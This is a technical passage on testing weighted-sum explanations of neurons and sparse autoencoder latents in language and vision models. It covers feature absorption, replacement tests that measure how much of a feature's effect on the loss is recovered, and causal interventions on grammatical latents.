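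Some misses result from how autoencoders are trained. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is certain. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the latents at the word itself. One latent in layer 3 fires on most words that begin with "s" and detects them with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "␣short", although the model can spell the word. A second latent, which responds to forms of "short", fires instead.

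The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "begins with s" and h the direction for "short", with length 1 and at right angles to each other. Most s-words then give the vector s, and "short" gives s + h. The obvious solution is one latent for each direction, so both fire at 1 on "short", for a total activity of 2. Chanin and colleagues compare this with a pair that works as follows:

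- The first latent computes ReLU((s − h)·x). This is 1 on other s-words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".
- The second latent computes ReLU(h·x), which is 1 on "short" and 0 on other s-words. Its decoder direction is s + h, so it rebuilds the whole vector without the first latent.

The reconstruction is equally good, but the total activity on "short" is now 1. The "short" latent has absorbed the letter. A linear explanation of the first latent would be

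activation ≈ 1 × (begins with s) − 1 × (token is "␣short")

This describes the latent accurately. On "short", the information about the initial "s" has moved to another latent, but a reader may well take the −1 to mean that the network doesn't register the letter. In the earlier example, the negative weight on "␣was" only cancelled the tag's prediction. Here the encoder does subtract something on "short", but the subtraction is part of the autoencoder and isn't evidence about the language model. The −1 doesn't correct a bad tag either, because a program can check a first letter without error.

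One can test whether absorption causes a negative weight by looking for other latents that fire on the token and checking whether their decoder directions include the missing property. In the real case, the "short" latent aligned with the letter direction only about a fifth as well as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. If a sum were fitted to the combined contribution of all the latents along the letter direction, the negative weight on "␣short" should mostly disappear.

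Absorption can also be partial. In a simulation where the strength of the broad property varied, the latent for that property usually fired at 1 but fell to 0.22 when the narrow property was present at full strength. When the narrow property occurred on its own 5% of the time, the broad latent fell only to 0.67. A linear explanation would give the narrow property weights of about −0.78 and −0.33 in these two cases, which look like mild preferences among words.

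More often, the exception won't appear in the sum. If s-words make up 8% of tokens and "␣short" makes up 0.02%, adding a term for "␣short" to the letter tag would raise the correlation by only about 0.001, below the 0.02 that Oikarinen and Weng's search requires. The sum would then be just "begins with s", with a nearly perfect score. Running every s-word in the vocabulary through the same prompt would reveal the exception.

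Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes their place. Ma and colleagues distinguish absorption, where a narrow concept takes over part of a broader one, from the effect in their own model, where a simple cue survives but the more varied content around it is lost.

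A latent can respond to a word without affecting anything later, as some of the plural latents in Pythia did, so the prompts alone could not show which latent the model relies on to spell "short". Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero at "␣short" and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the others. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the letter component from this latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer made a significant difference.

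## Tests that replace the feature inside the network

A sum can predict a feature well on ordinary and edited text and still be wrong at the few positions where later layers depend on it. To check for this, researchers put the sum's prediction in place of the feature and measure how much the network's output changes. For a neuron, the test takes three runs over the same held-out text:

1. The network runs normally, and the researcher records its loss at every position. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.
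2. The sum's prediction overwrites the neuron's activation at every position, and the later layers continue from there.
3. The neuron's average activation overwrites it instead. A sum with a constant and no other terms would predict this value, so this run shows the cost of having no explanation at all.

Replacing a latent takes an extra step because the SAE isn't part of the network. The researcher replaces the vector x with x + (â − a)d, where a is the latent's activation, â is the sum's prediction of a, and d is the latent's decoder direction. This leaves the rest of x unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

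### The share of the effect recovered

Oikarinen and Weng score an explanation by comparing the changes in loss:

score = 1 − Σ|L(sum) − L(intact)| / Σ|L(average) − L(intact)|

A perfect explanation scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Suppose the three runs give these losses at three positions:

| Position | Intact | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
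| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The sum changes the loss by 0.1 at each position, for a total of 0.3. The average changes it by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for a total of 1.0. The score is therefore 0.7.

Another common measure compares total losses. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) use it to check their autoencoders, with zero as the baseline instead of the average. Here it would give (6.6 − 6.1)/(6.6 − 6.0), or 0.83. This is higher than the score from absolute differences because both replacements lower the loss at position 2, which offsets some of the increase elsewhere. An explanation that raised the loss at half the positions and lowered it by the same amount at the rest would score perfectly, so the version with absolute differences is safer for a single feature.

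Both measures are ratios, so neither shows how large the feature's effect is. If ablating a latent barely changes the loss, the score is one tiny number divided by another. The total change under ablation should therefore always be reported with the score.

The score can also differ a lot from R². For a small error, the change in loss at a position is roughly g(â − a), where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the feature. R² treats equal errors alike at every position, whereas the replacement test gives more weight to positions where g is large and counts errors by their size instead of their square. In the earlier example, the latent is 10 at ten positions and 1 at another 90, and the narrow sum, which covers only the ten strong positions, had an R² of 0.92. If g has the same size everywhere, the baseline is zero, and we round the sum's tiny constant to zero, the narrow sum recovers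 100 of the 190 units of activation, or 53%. It recovers less if later layers use mainly the weak activations.

### Results on an image classifier

Before scoring explanations, Oikarinen and Weng asked which inputs matter most to a neuron's effect. They set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every image in the ImageNet validation set. A neuron's impact on an image is the average of the two changes, each as a share of the network's total. They ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the absolute impacts from the top:

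| Images included | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

Images in the top 2% have about five times the impact of an average image, but they are too few to account for most of the total. Their share of the impact increases with depth, from 2.7% in the first layer to 13.6% in the last block.

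These vision results shouldn't carry over to sparse latents, because zeroing a latent does nothing where it is already zero. If a latent is active on 0.2% of tokens, its entire effect comes from those tokens, including any effect on later tokens through attention. How that effect is distributed among the active positions is still an open question for each latent. GPT-2's neurons are more like ResNet's, because they are rarely exactly zero.

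Oikarinen and Weng then replaced each neuron in the last block with its predicted activation. They compared their explanations with those of three earlier methods, each of which gives a neuron a single description based on its strongest responses:

| Method | Average correlation | Average replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
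| weighted sum, human labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| weighted sum, SigLIP concepts | 0.377 | 0.073 |

The best weighted sums score more than three times as high as the best earlier method but still recover only 7% of the effect. A rough calculation suggests that their correlations should lead to about this score. With the best scaling, a prediction with correlation ρ leaves errors √(1 − ρ²) times as large as those from always predicting the average. If the loss changes in proportion to the size of the error, the score should be about 1 − √(1 − ρ²). For correlations of 0.292 and 0.377, this gives 0.044 and 0.074, almost exactly the published scores. The formula underestimates the published scores for the earlier methods, partly because averaging over neurons hides the few that those methods explain well. By the same formula, recovering half the effect requires a correlation of 0.87, and recovering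 90% requires 0.995.

The sums mostly fail to predict the activations in the first place, so the low scores don't point to a separate failure inside the network. Oikarinen and Weng suggest three possible causes: the neurons may have no simple explanation, the explanations may be poor, or the model that judges whether a concept is present may be inaccurate. They think the first causes much of the problem. With text, an inaccurate judging model would affect only the tags.

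The scores also depend on how the prediction is scaled. Choosing the scale and constant that best preserve the loss on validation images gave a score of 0.073, while matching them to the activations, as Bills and colleagues did, gave 0.060. The methods ranked in the same order either way. If a sum does well only with the first kind of scaling, its score comes partly from fitting the scaling to the network's output, so a comparison needs to scale every method's predictions the same way.

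### Rewriting a layer of a language model

The closest test on a language model used English descriptions instead of weighted sums. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) trained a transcoder to replace one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder has 32,768 latents and keeps the 32 with the largest activations at each position. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent. Llama 3 8B then received each description with a passage of text and rated how strongly the latent should activate on the last token.

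These ratings replaced the transcoder's encoder. Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to follow the same distribution as each latent's real activations, kept the 32 largest, and passed them to the decoder. To make the loss easier to interpret, they compared it with that of earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through training:

| Replacement for the MLP layer | Loss comparable to Pythia after |
|---|---|
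| transcoder with its real activations | about 25% of training |
| transcoder with all activations predicted from descriptions | 10–15% of training |
| zero vector | about the same as the row above |
| predicted activations without rescaling | hardly any training |

The transcoder already makes the model considerably worse, so the descriptions should be compared with the first row rather than the intact model. Even by that standard, they recovered almost nothing. Ignoring them and treating every latent as off would have done nearly as well. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only the latents with the best-scoring descriptions, the losses were similar to those from zeroing, and replacing randomly chosen latents gave worse losses. Results were similar for an SAE on the vector x at the same layer.

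They attribute this to the descriptions producing too many false alarms. A predictor that correctly identifies 99% of the inactive latents will still wrongly turn on about 330 of the 32,768, ten times as many as should be active. The measured figure was only about 80%, which means roughly 6,500 false alarms at each position. Rescaling removes most of these by setting weak predictions to zero, but it also removes many correct predictions.

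The rescaling may partly explain the poor result. With 32 of 32,768 latents active at once, an average latent is active only about ten times in the 10,000 prompts, which is little data for matching two distributions. Reducing the sample to 1,000 prompts made the loss much worse. When Paulo and Belrose matched the predictions to the real activations on the test prompts, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. They expect that 100,000 prompts would also be enough to beat zeroing, but the 10,000 they used already required 327 million predictions from Llama. They also predicted activations only at the last token of each prompt, so the test doesn't measure any effect on later tokens.

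Weighted sums would avoid some of these problems, because least squares puts each prediction on the right scale and computing 327 million sums takes very little time. But a sum can still be too broad. If a latent fires on one past-tense verb in fifty and the sum contains only the tense tag, the sum predicts 2% of the latent's usual strength on every past-tense verb. It doesn't overestimate the total activation, but it misses nearly all of the activation on the verbs where the latent fires.

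### A case where a sum of properties works

Replacement can succeed when the text varies in only a few known ways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". They replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with

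average + (vector for the name to predict) + (vector for the repeated name) + (vector for the order of the names)

This is a linear explanation of a whole vector instead of a single activation. Each term is the average output on sentences with that property minus the overall average. If the names and their order vary independently, these differences equal the weights from a regression.

Makelov and colleagues measured how much more probable the model considers the right name than the repeated one. On a logarithmic scale the difference, D, averages about 3.3 in the intact model, so the right name is about 27 times as likely. Their first test replaces the heads' outputs with the sum and checks whether D stays high. The second keeps only the average and the leftover, which is the part of the output that the sum fails to rebuild, and scores

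1 − |D(leftover) − D(average)| / |D(intact) − D(average)|

If D is 0.3 with the average alone and 0.6 with the leftover added, the score is 0.9. Without the second test, a sum could look sufficient even though the leftover could do the task equally well. Makelov and colleagues report that their sums pass both tests. The same tests would work for a single feature, with a − â as the leftover.

This success depends on knowing which properties to include. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from earlier research on how GPT-2 solves this task and found the choice crucial. Ordinary text has far more properties, and nobody has a comparable list for most features.

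They also changed one name to another by removing one SAE latent and adding another. They chose these latents either by how well each matched a name (measured by F1) or by how close the edit brought the vector to its target. The better autoencoders came closest to the supervised vectors under the second rule, which doesn't use interpretations. A latent that matches a property well is therefore not always the best one for changing it.

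### Whether the network uses grammatical latents

Tests on grammatical latents have produced clear positive and negative results. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small two-block transformers on artificial languages with known rules, including a fragment of English with ten words for each part of speech. Autoencoders on the first block's output had latents that correlated with parts of speech at 0.93 for conjunctions, 0.96 for verbs, 0.985 for adjectives and 0.999 for adverbs. The adjective tag alone would therefore account for 97% of its latent's variance.

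In this grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective. If the second block used the adjective latent, raising it should produce more nouns. Menon and colleagues held the latent at a fixed value at every token while the model generated sentences, and tried a range of values up to its observed maximum in either direction. Neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed. They report similar results for other parts of speech. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one latent had a correlation of 0.97 with whether exactly one more expression was needed, but intervening on it also had no effect.

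Brinkmann and colleagues found grammatical latents that do affect the output in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained probes for properties such as tense, gender and number in up to 23 languages, then found the latents that most influenced each probe. Zeroing the latents that mattered in at least two languages reduced the average performance of Llama's probes to 61%, close to chance. Zeroing only the quarter of these latents that mattered in the most languages reduced it to 64%. But a probe isn't part of the network, so this experiment locates the information without showing whether the model uses it.

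Brinkmann and colleagues tested directly whether the model uses its latents for grammar when it translates. They chose one latent per grammatical property, set it to a multiple of its maximum activation while the model translated a sentence, and checked whether the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. They used 64 sentences in each setting. Changing one latent was often enough to change the intended property, though for some properties it usually wasn't, and other grammatical properties seldom changed. They had to tune the strength for particular properties and languages, and the model sometimes produced nonsense.

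The plural latents that Solinsky and Pakhomov studied in Pythia-70m included both kinds, some that controlled the verb and some that didn't.

### Why the results differ

No study varies the task, the model and the intervention separately, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributes. The designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Menon and colleagues | Brinkmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
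| Network | two blocks, artificial grammar | 8 billion parameters, natural text |
| How they chose the latent | match with a part of speech | effect on a probe, then inspection by hand |
| Strength | within the observed maximum | multiples of the maximum, tuned for effect |
| Where they changed it | every token | last token at each step |
| Outcome | parts of speech in generated text | tense, gender or number of a translation |

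For the artificial grammar, a follow-up experiment by Menon and colleagues largely rules out the network and the strength as explanations. They trained new autoencoders with an additional penalty. If f and h are the latent activations at two tokens, G is the rest of the computation up to the output, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, the penalty is the squared difference between

G(λf + (1 − λ)h) and λG(f) + (1 − λ)G(h)

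A mixture of latents should therefore produce the same mixture of outputs. With the new autoencoders, latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs did change the generated text in the expected direction, over a similar range. The network had already been using part of speech, but the original adjective latent wasn't a good way to control it.

Redundancy among the latents probably explains why. In the original experiment, the second block received only the autoencoder's reconstruction. The sentences stayed as grammatical as before, so information about adjectives must have reached that block through other latents. The autoencoder that Menon and colleagues list for the part-of-speech latents keeps 128 of its 1,024 latents active, so several could easily carry the same information.

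Guo and colleagues give a minimal example of the same problem, in which two parts of a network always have the same value but the output depends only on the second. Both predict the output perfectly, but changing the first has no effect. Similarly, if two latents fire identically on plural nouns, the plural tag describes both equally well, even if later layers respond to only one.

The part of speech also matters. In the artificial grammar, an adjective, verb or adverb always allows the same set of next words. The words allowed after a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, which the network has to compute through attention. Menon and colleagues suggest that their penalty favors latents with a nearly linear effect on the output, so it picks out adjectives, verbs and adverbs but misses nouns, pronouns and conjunctions. Grammatical number in real English is more like the noun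 case, because the network has to retrieve it from the noun when predicting a later verb.

How researchers select latents may matter even more. Guo and colleagues compared statistical scores for finding latents with the effects of changing those latents in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent with the highest discovery score barely changed this, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the general pattern was similar. When they selected sets of up to ten latents on one group of prompts and removed them on another, sets chosen using the model's gradients had larger effects than sets chosen using correlation in every combination of model and task.

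The mismatch arose partly because the statistical probe measured latents only at the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable estimated effect even though the probe implied almost none, and nearly all of these latents never fired at that token. A grammatical latent firing on a noun that matters several words later would be easy to miss for the same reason.

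The eleven tasks in this comparison cover facts, antonyms, spelling, arithmetic and patterns within a prompt. None tests tense or part of speech, so the results support a general warning about selection but don't show how many grammatical latents the network uses.

The strength of the interventions also limits what the translation results show. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effect of small changes almost exactly, and usually predicted the direction of the effect at a latent's maximum activation. At five times the maximum, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. A latent that changes the tense of a translation at several times its normal maximum may contribute little to tense at the levels it reaches in ordinary text.

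### When a feature's use differs from its trigger

A failed intervention might only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong effect. A latent that fires on past-tense verbs could help the model choose the tense of the next verb, predict "yesterday", or recognize a story. A test of the next verb would miss the other two. Even in the artificial grammar, an adjective latent is expected to affect nouns. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some latents strongly affected a probe but didn't similarly affect what the model wrote, and they suggest that recognizing a grammatical property and producing it may be partly separate.

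This is a good reason not to call a latent unused after one narrow test. It applies less to a replacement test on the total loss, because that test requires no guess about the latent's purpose. If replacing the latent with the sum's predictions leaves the loss unchanged everywhere, the sum preserves whatever later layers use from the latent to predict that text. The test has to include text where the latent matters and measure the loss on later tokens too. A replacement that changes the loss by 1 at one position in 10,000 changes the average by only 0.0001, so the largest individual changes are worth reading. They may also suggest what the latent is for, which the weights on its input can't show.

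The opposite case is harder to detect without replacement. Suppose past-tense forms make up 5% of positions, and a latent is 2.0 on nine-tenths of them, 2.4 on the rest, which are participles such as "caught" in "was caught", and 0 on all other tokens. Suppose only one later neuron uses the latent's value a, computing ReLU(a − 2.2), so it outputs 0.2 on participles and 0 elsewhere. A sum with only the past-tense tag predicts 2.04 on every past-tense form, which gives an R² of 0.996. But 2.04 is below 2.2, so the neuron never fires when the prediction replaces the latent. It never fires when the latent's average of 0.102 replaces it either, so the two runs have the same loss and the share of the effect recovered is zero.
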